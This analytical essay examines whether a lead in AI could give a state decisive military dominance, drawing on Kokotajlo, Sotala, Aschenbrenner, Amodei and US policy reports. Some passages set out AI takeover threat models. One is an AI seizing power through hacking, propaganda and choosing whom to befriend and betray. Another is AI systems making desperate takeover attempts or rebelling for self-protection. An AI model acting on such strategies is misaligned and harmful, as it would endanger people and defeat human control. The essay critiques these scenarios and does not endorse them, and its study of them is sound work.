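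Critics disputed several steps in the argument. Christiano replied that most firms pay to use one another's private technology. He argued that a project that sold nothing would lose the income it needed to buy computing power and other people's inventions, and would fall behind. Wei Dai, another participant, suggested that such a project could sell the use of its AI without revealing how it worked, as Google does with its search engine, though customers would then share some of the benefit.

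Other readers doubted the military comparison. Kokotajlo had imagined the Germany of 1939 moved to 1910, where he thought it could defeat everyone. One critic answered that its tanks would soon have run out of fuel because the world of 1910 could not have supplied enough. The same critic noted that the United States was roughly thirty years ahead of its opponents in Afghanistan and still failed to achieve its political aims. Another pointed out that a company with a thirty-year lead in one technology differs from a country with a thirty-year lead in all of them. The company would need time to turn its designs into weapons, and rivals could steal the designs in the meantime. Kokotajlo's analogy leaves out this conversion problem because the armies he moved through time already had their equipment.

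A few months later, Kokotajlo withdrew his central argument because of an error that none of these critics had found. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the world's leading projects found 100 ideas a year in the industrial era. A thirty-year lead was then 3,000 ideas. If the pace rises tenfold, the lead needed for dominance falls to three years, which at the new pace is still 3,000 ideas. But a project that was three years ahead at the old pace has only 300 secret ideas, and rivals finding 1,000 a year can match those in less than four months. To become dominant, the project has to increase its stock of secrets tenfold.

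Whether a leading project can keep its lead depends on how much of its progress comes from its own secret work. If every project keeps all its work secret, the leader stays three years ahead, like the first of two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. But if 90 per cent of the ideas a project uses are public, then when progress speeds up, its rivals advance almost as fast as it does, and its lead in time shrinks. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead under those conditions would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one in the twentieth century. He still thought a decisive advantage was possible, for instance if one company was doing 30 per cent of the strategically important research when the takeoff began.

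Christiano and Kokotajlo also agreed that a state might pull ahead, which matters more for national strategy than the withdrawn argument does. Christiano doubted that a company could pull ahead of the world, but he said it "wouldn't be crazy" for a major power to do so and eventually win a war easily. He expected this to take less and less time if economic and technological progress accelerated. Kokotajlo suggested that a state could avoid the funding problem by taxing an economy that was growing on public AI and spending the money on a secret project, whose budget would then grow along with everyone else's. The case against a single frontrunner therefore did not rule out an American or Chinese victory, though neither man explained how the winner would deal with nuclear retaliation.

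### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Kokotajlo's next essay, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), challenged the assumption that a would-be conqueror needs more power than all its opponents combined. It described three early sixteenth-century campaigns.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and took the Aztec capital two years later. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, captured the emperor at a meeting, and ruled through him and then through other puppet rulers. Between 1506 and 1513, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, although some of the states he fought had more cannons than he did.

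Kokotajlo wanted to show that a modest technological edge can have very large results. Judging by equipment alone, he later said, he would have expected the Spaniards to beat a force perhaps ten times their size, yet they brought down empires about ten thousand times larger. Their weapons were better but not overwhelming. In a talk that summer, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he added that early firearms took about two minutes to reload and that many Spaniards gave up their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good. He attributed the rest of their success to experience. Their opponents had never dealt with such visitors, but Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had been building forts along the African coast for generations.

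He described conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings new allies for the next battle. On this view, an AI might be able to take power without miraculous inventions, using better software for drones, missile defence, hacking and propaganda, and good judgement about whom to befriend and when to betray them.

Readers including Matthew Barnett objected that disease was the main reason the Spanish conquests succeeded. Smallpox and other Old World infections killed a large part of the indigenous population, by some estimates more than 90 per cent over the whole period. An epidemic killed the Inca emperor and set off a civil war over the succession before Pizarro arrived. Africans already had immunity to these diseases, and Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, even though many African states had no better technology than the Aztecs.

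Kokotajlo at first conceded that his conclusion might hold only "in times of chaos & disruption", but he withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. He noted that Cortés had won several battles against much larger forces and gained important allies before smallpox reached Mexico. He also cited Afonso, who had no help from plague or civil war. But Afonso wanted ports and did not try to subdue the empires behind them, and both campaigns that ended in domination involved an epidemic. Cortés's early battles show that a technological edge could get him into the capital, but they don't show that he would have taken it without the disease.

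Cortés's reliance on local allies raises a different difficulty. In the final assault on Tenochtitlan, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. Many of the warriors already hated Aztec rule and had their own reasons to fight. One can describe the war as a rebellion that the Spaniards joined, led and afterwards exploited. Kokotajlo replies that an AI would find such helpers too. Because a better AI does not create such helpers, his reply extends to a government only if its rival has subjects or neighbours who are ready to revolt.

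Asked how many conquerors had failed, Kokotajlo guessed that between six and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or similar causes. He said that Cortés and Pizarro had both come close to the same end, but he still found the success rate striking because the two largest American empires fell at the first attempt. Even a fairly high success rate might not tempt a modern government, because a great power that attacks another has a great deal to lose. Cortés had little to go back to, since he was acting illegally and had destroyed his ships.

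The main weakness of the analogy for US strategy is that the victims had no deterrent. The Aztecs could kill Spaniards in Mexico but could not harm Seville. Cortés could gamble on an uncertain advantage because Spain would have lost only a few hundred men if he failed. Both he and Pizarro also gained much of their power by capturing an emperor, an early form of decapitation strike. Nuclear powers keep submarines at sea and plan for the loss of their leaders so that such a strike won't work. The conquests therefore give some support to the conversion link, by showing that small advantages can accumulate into large ones, but none to disarmament. This problem was still unresolved when the comparison returned to the debate in 2025.

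### Major strategic advantage

Kaj Sotala asked whether the concept of a decisive strategic advantage was needed to explain why AI is dangerous, while Hanson and Christiano questioned whether anyone could get one. Sotala had earlier used Bostrom's standard. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala 2016) listed four routes by which AIs could gain a decisive advantage over people, including a gradual transfer of economic control. His 2018 chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* introduced a weaker standard than Bostrom's.

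*Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018), a summary of the chapter, defines a major strategic advantage as an advantage, technological or otherwise, large enough to put human society at risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe here means serious damage worldwide and at least ten million deaths. An AI that destroyed civilization and perished with it would not have had a decisive strategic advantage, because it would never have dominated the world. Sotala thought that a theory of AI risk should not exclude this case.

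He also doubted that an AI would wait until it was sure of winning. Suppose two AIs could each take over the world if they had enough time to prepare. The longer one waits, the more likely the other is to move first. An AI with a one-in-ten chance of success today should act today if it expects the chance to fall to one in twenty next year. Several weak systems might therefore make desperate attempts that fail but kill millions of people. An AI might also rebel for a smaller purpose, such as protecting itself from a more powerful system.

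The weaker standard also requires less intelligence. Sotala used "crucial capabilities" for the particular skills that make a system dangerous, and discussed biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation. An AI with such skills might be poor at almost everything else. The level of skill it would need depends on the defences it faces, so better protection against epidemics increases the skill needed for a biological attack.

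Sotala remarked that whoever is authorized to use a nuclear power's arsenal can already start a world war without superhuman intelligence. By his definition, several governments have had a major strategic advantage for decades. Under nuclear deterrence, more than one state can cause a catastrophe, but none can dominate. This weaker notion therefore supports worrying about AI but does little to support racing to build it, because a country can have good reason to fear a rival's AI, or its own, without reason to think that finishing first would make it safe.

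### US policy texts

Early US policy writers mostly asked how AI would change the competition among existing powers. In July 2017, Greg Allen and Taniel Chan published *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a study for Harvard's Belfer Center that the US intelligence community's research agency had requested. They judged that AI could transform national security "on a par with nuclear weapons, aircraft, computers, and biotech".

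Each of those technologies spread to several countries, and none allowed its inventor to rule the others. Allen and Chan expected AI to spread too. They warned that commercial drones might give weak states and non-state groups a kind of long-range precision strike, and that automation could make sophisticated hacking available to many more buyers. They discussed military, informational and economic superiority, and recommended that the United States preserve its technological leadership, support peaceful uses and reduce catastrophic risks. They claimed that a lead in AI is valuable and perhaps a source of military superiority, but not that the leader could disarm a nuclear rival.

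Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. It was chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google and later a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*. In their final report of March 2021, the commissioners warned that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era" and that China could overtake it as the world leader in AI within a decade. They called for armed forces ready to use AI by 2025, a large increase in research spending, and a lead of at least two generations over China in advanced microchips.

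A two-generation lead is a definite, limited target that suits a country trying to stay ahead in a long competition. The commissioners also proposed talks with Russia and China on how AI might affect stability in a crisis, and sought commitments from both that only humans would authorize the use of nuclear weapons. They therefore expected both rivals to retain effective deterrents. They wanted to win the competition in AI, but they described winning as continued leadership, with better-equipped forces and a stronger economy. None of these proposals requires a decisive strategic advantage.

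On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in a speech that the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead in certain key technologies. He said the country now had to maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational ones such as advanced logic and memory chips. Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, citing their use in weapons development and military planning.

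Sullivan's phrase comes closest to the logic of a decisive advantage, because it sets no point at which the lead is big enough. Someone who believed that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the world would want the same policy, but so would someone who thought only that chips improve many other technologies at once, which was the reason Sullivan gave. His words support the claim that a lead is valuable and a larger one is better, but he was speaking of chips, not superintelligence, and he did not say what such a lead would allow the United States to do to China.

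In October 2023, the Biden administration issued an executive order that used a standard closer to Sotala's than to Bostrom's, because it addressed AI capabilities that could contribute to a catastrophe without giving anyone command of the world. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests to the government. It defined the models of concern by their potential to help non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, to enable powerful cyberattacks, or to evade human control through deception.

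## Situational Awareness (2024) and the length of lead it needs

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner claimed that an AI lead of a couple of years, or perhaps only months, would let the United States defeat a nuclear power. US officials had asked for a larger lead without claiming this.

Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to get AI systems that are much smarter than people to follow human intentions. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He said that he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document and that the company treated this as a leak, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. He then founded an investment fund for AGI and launched the 165-page series alongside it. This gave him a financial interest in people believing that AGI was close, which is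 a reason to check his numbers carefully.

The series reached people well outside the AI field. Pimpale credits it with much of the attention that decisive strategic advantage now gets in AI policy, and notes that Ivanka Trump publicly called it "an excellent and important read".

### From automated researchers to new weapons

In the second chapter, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner argued for a rapid takeoff. He thought it plausible that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. By then, he expected companies to own enough chips to run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers, compared with a few hundred at a leading laboratory in 2024. Soon afterwards, they would be able to run these AI researchers at ten or more times human speed.

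Leopold Aschenbrenner measured progress in effective compute, which treats better algorithms as equivalent to more computing power. From trends in image recognition and language models, he estimated that better algorithms had been roughly tripling effective compute every year. Ten years at that rate would multiply it by about 100,000, and he expected automated AI researchers to make the same gain in a year or less. He compared this to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, but starting from AI that already matched experts.

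Aschenbrenner estimated that a million times more research effort would make research only about ten times faster, mainly because 100 million automated researchers would have to share the same chips to test their ideas. He argued that they could use those chips at least ten times as efficiently as people do. Colleagues told him that most projects could use three to ten times less computing power by avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments. He also noted that senior researchers can often predict the result of an experiment that a junior colleague wants to run.

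Aschenbrenner's friend James Bradbury raised the objection that Aschenbrenner considered most compelling. If more researchers would speed up progress so much, tens of thousands of academics should be contributing more to the leading models. Bradbury argued that they contribute so little because they lack computing power. Aschenbrenner replied that few good academics had been working on language models, and that those who were had no access to what the laboratories had learned. He added that Google DeepMind reportedly had far more computing power for experiments than OpenAI but had not pulled far ahead. These replies weaken the objection, but his tenfold figure still depends heavily on informal estimates of how much computing power researchers waste.

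Aschenbrenner also considered whether an intelligence explosion would fizzle out as ideas became harder to find. Bostrom called this problem recalcitrance, and Grace had complained that he gave no figures for it. Aschenbrenner estimated that over four years algorithms had become about 100 times more efficient, while the research staff of a leading laboratory had grown perhaps tenfold. If that is right, each improvement in AI adds more research effort than the next improvement requires, and the process can sustain itself. But he counted only staff. Laboratories also bought much larger computers in those years, so part of the progress may have come from running more experiments, which automated researchers could not do just by copying themselves.

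Allowing for such obstacles, *Situational Awareness* predicted that AI would speed up work by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027, by at least 3 times a year later, and by at least 10 times in 2028 or 2029, with superintelligence following by the end of the decade. This is a moderate takeoff in Bostrom's terms, and it has the most detailed support in the series.

In the chapter "The Free World Must Prevail," *Situational Awareness* argues that billions of automated scientists and engineers would make a century of progress in military technology in less than a decade. It applies that pace to the twentieth century, so that armies go from horses and trenches to modern tanks in a couple of years, reach supersonic aircraft and nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and then acquire stealth and precision weapons. Robot factories would also multiply, so the leader would have not only better weapons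 but more of them, such as millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

Aschenbrenner gives much less support for this step than for the first. He expects AI research to accelerate early partly because researchers can do all of it on computers, without the laboratory work of biology or the machines of robotics. By the same reasoning, research on submarines and missiles should accelerate less. He replies that superintelligence would solve robotics, that robots could work at ten times human speed, and that simulation could replace many physical tests. But he allows that robots might cause "a few years of delay". He is discussing leads of one to three years, so a rival might have its own superintelligence before the leader's robots were ready.

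Aschenbrenner concedes that nobody knows "the limits of science and the many frictions that could slow things down". But he argues that a decisive military advantage doesn't require godlike inventions, only the sort of technological gap that has already decided a war.

### The Gulf War

Situational Awareness cites the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, roughly matched the American-led coalition in troops, tanks and artillery, and had plenty of time to dig in. An attacker would normally want three to five times as many soldiers as a defender in that position, but the coalition destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. By the paper's figures, 292 coalition personnel and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000.

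Aschenbrenner attributes the coalition's decisive victory in the 1991 Gulf War to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, including guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. None of this technology was beyond the Iraqis' comprehension. He concludes that a lead of "a year or two or three" on superintelligence could be as decisive.

The war shows that a gap of a few decades can decide a battle between armies of similar size. It is less clear how much of the result was due to technology, since the ground war followed more than five weeks of bombing. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that the coalition's losses were so low because its advanced weapons met an unskilled opponent. On his account, Iraqi units prepared their positions badly and failed to post adequate lookouts, and a better-trained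 army with the same equipment would have inflicted far heavier losses.

The coalition had also spent years buying its equipment and training with it, then months moving it to the Gulf. Like Kokotajlo's comparison of armies from different decades, the analogy starts with troops who already have their weapons, so it leaves out most of the conversion link.

The greatest limitation of the Gulf War comparison is that Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the United States could attack without risking its own cities. Even without that risk, it stopped after liberating Kuwait and left Saddam Hussein in power. The war is therefore an example of overwhelming military superiority, which falls well short of domination.

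### The claim about nuclear weapons

Aschenbrenner recognises that the Gulf War doesn't settle whether the advantage would overcome a nuclear deterrent. He thinks it likely that it would be "decisive enough even to preemptively take out an adversary's nuclear deterrent". In his scenario, better sensors would find the quietest submarines and mobile land launchers. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would slip into the adversary's country and sabotage its nuclear forces. Missile defences would stop any missiles that were still launched, perhaps with thousands of interceptors for each one. He adds that superintelligence might discover something new, such as a way to deactivate every warhead remotely.

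Aschenbrenner supports his argument with specific mechanisms, though only briefly. He doesn't discuss how the defender might respond, for example with decoys, quieter submarines or a policy of launching as soon as it detected an attack. He also doesn't explain how the attacker could be sure beforehand that everything would work at once.

Situational Awareness uses missile defence to show how high the standard for a decisive advantage is. In April 2024 Iran launched 300 missiles at Israel by the paper's count, and Israel and its allies intercepted 99 per cent of them. That was a great success against conventional weapons, but if the remaining three missiles had carried nuclear warheads, they could have destroyed three cities.

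### What he inherited and what he added

Several parts of the argument are much older than 2024. The chapter on superintelligence opens with I. J. Good's passage on the intelligence explosion, though the quotation stops just before his condition that the machine be docile enough to control. A paragraph on Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso links to Kokotajlo's essay without naming him. The text of the two chapters doesn't name Bostrom either, although its central claim is close to his. Aschenbrenner writes of a "decisive military advantage", where Bostrom wrote of a decisive strategic advantage.

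Aschenbrenner added figures for the speed of takeoff, drawing partly on growth models by Tom Davidson and Carl Shulman and on estimates by the research group Epoch AI. He described the advantage as belonging to a state and its allies, whereas Bostrom had considered a project of any kind or the machine itself. He also tried to explain how the winner would deal with nuclear retaliation, a problem that neither Bostrom nor Kokotajlo had solved.

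He also differed from Bostrom about control. He wrote that controlling systems much smarter than people was an unsolved problem and could easily go wrong during a rapid takeoff, but he believed researchers could solve it. His case for winning depends on that belief, because a state cannot win with a superintelligence it cannot control.

### How long a lead the argument needs

Simple arithmetic shows what his claims about the length of the lead assume. Let *k* be the number of years of ordinary military progress that the leader makes in one calendar year, and let *L* be its lead in years. When the rival reaches superintelligence, the leader's technology is ahead by about

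*gap = k × L*

The exact figure is slightly smaller, (*k* − 1) × *L*, because the rival makes some ordinary progress while it waits. A century of progress in a decade means *k* is 10. The table compares several leads with the Gulf War gap of 20 to 30 years.

| Lead | Gap if *k* = 3 | Gap if *k* = 10 | *k* needed for a gap of 20 to 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 year | 3.3 years | 60 to 90 |
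| 7 months | 1.8 years | 5.8 years | 34 to 51 |
| 1 year | 3 years | 10 years | 20 to 30 |
| 2 years | 6 years | 20 years | 10 to 15 |
| 3 years | 9 years | 30 years | 7 to 10 |

At the rate of progress *Situational Awareness* assumes, a lead of two or three years would be enough to reproduce the Gulf War gap. A one-year lead would produce only half of the smallest gap the paper mentions. A four-month lead would put the leader a little over three years ahead, which is about the difference between one version of a fighter aircraft and the next. For four months to be enough, military research would have to run 60 to 90 times faster than it does now.

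The formula is greatly simplified. It holds *k* constant, but research might keep accelerating, which would make a short lead more valuable. It omits the numerical advantage the leader would gain if robot factories multiply. It also treats all technologies alike, although some depend on slow tests at sea or in the air. Finally, it leaves out anything the rival learns from the leader, although shared ideas were the reason Kokotajlo's calculation failed.

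The time it takes to build weapons also matters. Suppose both sides need a year to turn a design into a fielded weapon, and the leader has a two-year lead with *k* at 10. When the rival gets its superintelligence, the leader has fielded only half of its gain. The full gap appears a year later, and the rival can spend that year using its own superintelligence to look for cheap countermeasures.

The arithmetic measures only the gap in technology. A 20-year gap was enough against Iraq, but it might not be enough against a country with nuclear-armed submarines at sea. For example, the United States of 2026 probably could not disarm the Russia of 2006.

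### The claim that months could be enough

Aschenbrenner has a different reason for thinking that a lead of months could be decisive. If the intelligence explosion is rapid, a few months might separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI. He estimates a 100,000-fold gain in effective compute over a year. At a steady rate, a four-month lead would then be a nearly 50-fold advantage in effective compute, somewhat less than the increase in training compute from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

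*Situational Awareness* suggests that the first superintelligences might shut down an opponent's military by hacking, direct small drones to threaten every opposing leader, or design biological weapons. All of these avoid the slow work of building new weapons on a large scale, so they are suitable examples of what a short lead might allow.

But he introduces them with "perhaps" and gives no evidence that any of them would work. A cyberattack would have to disable every system that could launch a nuclear weapon, including those that armed forces keep disconnected from outside networks. Drones that threatened a nuclear state's leaders would have to overcome its existing plans for losing them. A biological weapon would fail Pimpale's test of political will in a democracy. The claim about months is therefore much weaker than the argument for a lead of two or three years.

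Aschenbrenner relies on the claim that a lead of months would be decisive when he rejects an arms-control treaty. In a footnote, he describes the arms cuts that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to in the 1980s as stable, because each kept thousands of warheads and neither could get far ahead by cheating. An agreement to hold no weapons at all, or one made while technology is changing quickly, is unstable because a country that cheated could soon get far ahead. He thinks a treaty on AI would be unstable "if mere months of lead on AGI would give an utterly decisive advantage". If a decisive advantage requires a lead of years, inspectors have longer to discover a secret project and other countries have longer to respond, so a treaty looks less hopeless than he suggests.

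### What else the lead has to pay for

Aschenbrenner also wants to use the lead for safety. He expects the United States may have to pause for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or divert much of its computing power, to make sure it can control its AI systems. He says a two-year lead would allow enough time for this but a two-month lead would not.

Months of lead used for a pause cannot also be used to gain a military advantage. At *k* = 10, a six-month pause gives up five years of military progress. A two-year lead then yields a gap of 15 years, which is less than the coalition had over Iraq. A government that had counted on dominance would therefore face pressure to shorten the pause.

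In another footnote he writes that rivals would know the window was closing, so they would have a "big incentive" to disable the leader's computing clusters before it could build missile defences or drone swarms. He writes in the main text that the incentives for first strikes would at first be "tremendous", and that the contest might take place during a world war.

*Situational Awareness* proposes two remedies. First, the US government would run the superintelligence project and guard its data centres against sabotage and attack. Second, once it was clear that the United States would win, the government would offer its adversaries a deal. If they gave up their own projects, it would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in their affairs. The essay compares this to the offer of civilian nuclear technology under the non-proliferation regime.

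The deal in this plan becomes attractive to China only when China is convinced that it will lose, which is also when it has the strongest reason to attack. The promise not to interfere would also have to come from a state that was about to become strong enough to break it. Aschenbrenner gives reasons for the non-interference link, but several of them count against him.

### How long leads last

A two-year lead was already optimistic when Aschenbrenner wrote *Situational Awareness*. He expected that within a few years, American laboratories' better algorithms would be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. He also estimated that bigger computers and better algorithms together were multiplying effective compute by about ten each year. At that rate, the algorithmic advantage would amount to a lead of one or two years.

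Leopold Aschenbrenner did not expect the US lead to last without much better security. China could already make chips comparable to those Nvidia had sold a few years earlier. He estimated that Huawei's best AI chip was two to three times worse than Nvidia's in performance for the money, but chips were only part of the cost of a data centre. China had also added about as much electricity capacity in the previous decade as the entire US had. He noted that OpenAI had looked far ahead of Google in late 2022, but Google had become a serious competitor within a year and a half.

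Theft could remove the rest of the lead. Aschenbrenner thought that the most important algorithmic secrets could be explained in an hour-long phone call. If spies stole the model's weights, the numbers that a system learns in training, China could start its own intelligence explosion without training its own model, and might then overtake the United States by being less careful. As examples of secrets that had already got out, he cited a criminal hack of Nvidia and US charges against a Google employee accused of stealing chip designs.

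Later estimates put the lead in months. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. In October 2025 it had estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about three months behind the best models of any kind. If the second estimate is right, a government with enough chips could have a system close to the frontier without stealing anything. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using fraudulent accounts to train their models on answers from its model Claude, which is another way to catch up without taking the weights.

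At *k* = 10, a lead of seven months produces a gap of about six years. A gap of that size might be enough to win a war between conventional forces, but it is far smaller than the gap in the Gulf War.

These estimates compare public models and don't measure a military gap. They may be too low, because companies use their newest systems internally before releasing them. They also don't account for how many copies of a model each country can run. If two countries had the same model but one had a tenth of the other's chips, it would have only a tenth as many automated researchers. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that China was several years behind the United States in producing advanced chips in quantity. This lead is longer than the one in models, and it might matter more during an intelligence explosion.

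A country's armed forces may be slow to adopt what its companies invent. A rival seven months behind in AI models could be ahead in drones or shipbuilding, and a model's score in mathematics or programming doesn't measure its ability to find submarines.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The calculation also depends on *k*, and the first evidence on it was discouraging. In 2025 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source programmers and 246 real tasks. The programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. But the tools dated from early 2025, and AI systems have improved a great deal since.

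The companies report something very different. Amodei wrote in the same essay that AI was writing much of Anthropic's code and was already "substantially accelerating" the company's work on the next generation of systems. He thought AI might be able to build its successor without human help in one or two years. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that AI does 90 per cent of the programming for Anthropic's products. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published that June, reported that AI wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its products and systems in May.

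AI can write a large share of the code without speeding up research by a large factor. Aschenbrenner explains why when he discusses bottlenecks. If AI does 70 per cent of a job, people still have to do the other 30 per cent, so the job goes only about 3.3 times as fast even if the AI's part takes no time. Suppose that programming is half of AI research and AI does 90 per cent of the programming instantly. Research as a whole then goes about 1.8 times as fast, which is within the range he predicted for 2026 or 2027. The one-half figure is only an illustration, and the companies that report how much of their code AI writes gain from appearing to be ahead.

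METR also tracks the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take skilled people. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it found that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. This more than twofold speedup could come from larger computers and new training methods as easily as from AI's own contribution to research, so it doesn't isolate the effect Aschenbrenner described.

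The evidence is consistent with the early stages of Aschenbrenner's timetable, but it doesn't show that AI research has become ten times faster. It provides even less evidence of such a speedup in military research, which his argument requires. Pimpale adds that today's language models need long training runs, which makes a takeoff over months or years more likely than one over days, and a decisive advantage therefore less likely.

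### Dario Amodei's entente

In October 2024, four months after *Situational Awareness*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a related strategy in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The essay was mostly about what AI could do for health, prosperity and peace, but its section on politics called for an "entente" of democracies that would seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, if only a temporary one. The democracies would secure their supply of chips, build quickly, and deny chips and chipmaking equipment to their adversaries.

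The coalition would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and would offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported it. As more countries joined, its opponents would become isolated, until they preferred accepting the offer to competing. Amodei hoped that this might lead to an "eternal 1991" in which democracies kept the upper hand.

His main reason was political. He saw nothing in AI that would naturally favour democracy, and he expected it to improve propaganda and surveillance, which help autocrats. He concluded that democracies had to make sure they were the stronger side. This is a reason to want military superiority, but he didn't explain how AI would produce it, how long a lead it would require, or what would become of Russian and Chinese nuclear weapons.

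He predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, which again makes *k* about 10. He thought progress would not be much faster than that because experiments take time, data are scarce, and laws and institutions slow it down. If the same limits apply to weapons, they are evidence that the lead would need to be years rather than months.

The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, called the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests. He argued that companies were closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so a race would end with the machines in charge and no country winning. His objection was to the premise that the country that built AGI could control it, which Amodei's proposal barely addressed.

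### Amodei's position in 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says that if a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" chose to take over the world, it would have a fairly good chance of succeeding. He rejects the view that AI will inevitably seek power, but he accepts that companies find their systems hard to predict and control, and considers loss of control a real risk.

He also discusses nuclear deterrence, which he had left out in 2024. He is "not totally sure" that nuclear weapons can deter an attack by a country with powerful AI. AI might find and strike submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. A country might also take control of another through surveillance and propaganda, without doing anything that would clearly justify a nuclear response. He admits that these scenarios may all be infeasible, but he considers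 the stakes too high to take the risk.

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably defeat a nuclear deterrent, while Amodei says only that it might. Amodei's weaker claim is easier to defend, and it is enough for his purpose because he is mainly asking whether democracies could protect themselves if China developed superintelligence first. A government should prepare for a small chance of losing its deterrent, even though it could not plan to attack a nuclear power on similarly low odds of success.

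He answers the objection that countries could develop countermeasures by saying they would need AI of comparable strength to do so. Taken alone, this supports keeping up with China, a much more modest goal than dominating it. He goes further for two reasons. Each generation of AI can help build the next, so the leader might gain a "runaway advantage" that nobody could overcome. He also thinks democracies ultimately have to "match and outclass" autocracies militarily. A coalition with the strongest AI could contain autocratic states and limit their abuses as well as defend itself.

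Amodei argues for the lead link, the runaway advantage, by pointing out that AI already helps to write its successors. But he doesn't weigh this against the ideas, technology and models that rivals can copy, buy or steal.

The essay places new limits on how the winner may use AI. Democracies should use it for national defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, and he worries that a handful of people could operate an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. He ranks democracies with advanced AI as the next most serious threat after the Chinese Communist Party, with AI companies lower on the list. In 2024 he had written mainly about how democracies could get the upper hand, but here he also asks what would stop their governments from using the same power against their own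 citizens.

Critics disagreed about how much had changed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found the essay "entirely consistent" with Amodei's earlier statements. It was consistent with them on the need for democratic superiority. Current Affairs objected that he still had a "shockingly simplistic view of international relations" in which good democracies must stop bad autocracies. The Decoder reported that others pointed to Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon, which gives the company an interest in the policy its chief executive recommends.

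Chinese leaders could doubt that their nuclear-armed submarines would protect them from an American superintelligence, just as Amodei doubts that American submarines would protect the United States from a Chinese one. China is behind in chips and, by Epoch AI's figures, several months behind in models, so its leaders have more reason to worry. The same caution that leads Amodei to recommend staying ahead could lead Beijing to try to stop the United States before it builds superintelligence.

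## The congressional commission's Manhattan Project recommendation (November 2024)

On 19 November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress to fund a race to AGI. The commissioners said that being first was vital, but unlike Aschenbrenner and Amodei, they offered no argument in their report or public statements that AGI would give the winner a decisive advantage.

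### The Commission and its standing

Congress created the Commission in 2000 to study how trade and economic ties with China affect US national security. Congressional leaders of both parties appoint its twelve members. In 2024 they included Aaron Friedberg, a Princeton political scientist, Randall Schriver, a former Pentagon official, and Michael Kuiken, a former Senate aide. Another member, Jacob Helberg, was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the US military.

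The Commission can hold hearings and give advice but cannot spend money or make law. The Decoder's headline, *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, credited the proposal to Congress, which had not endorsed it. Still, people in Washington read the Commission's reports. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, called the Commission well respected in Washington, while Tong, in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, described it as known for hawkish proposals.

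All twelve members of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission voted for its 2024 report, according to the covering letter to Congress. The vote covered 32 recommendations on subjects from online shopping to biotechnology, so it doesn't show how closely each member considered AGI.

### What the commissioners asked for

In their first recommendation, the commissioners asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. They defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task".

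An AI that was only as good as people in every domain would meet the first standard, but only something close to superintelligence would meet the second. Anyone carrying out the recommendation would have to guess which of the two to build.

Early press reports by MeriTalk (a news site that covers government technology), Ball and The Washington Times quoted the Commission as writing that AGI would "usurp the sharpest human minds". The Commission's own copies say "surpass", so it probably corrected the word after publication.

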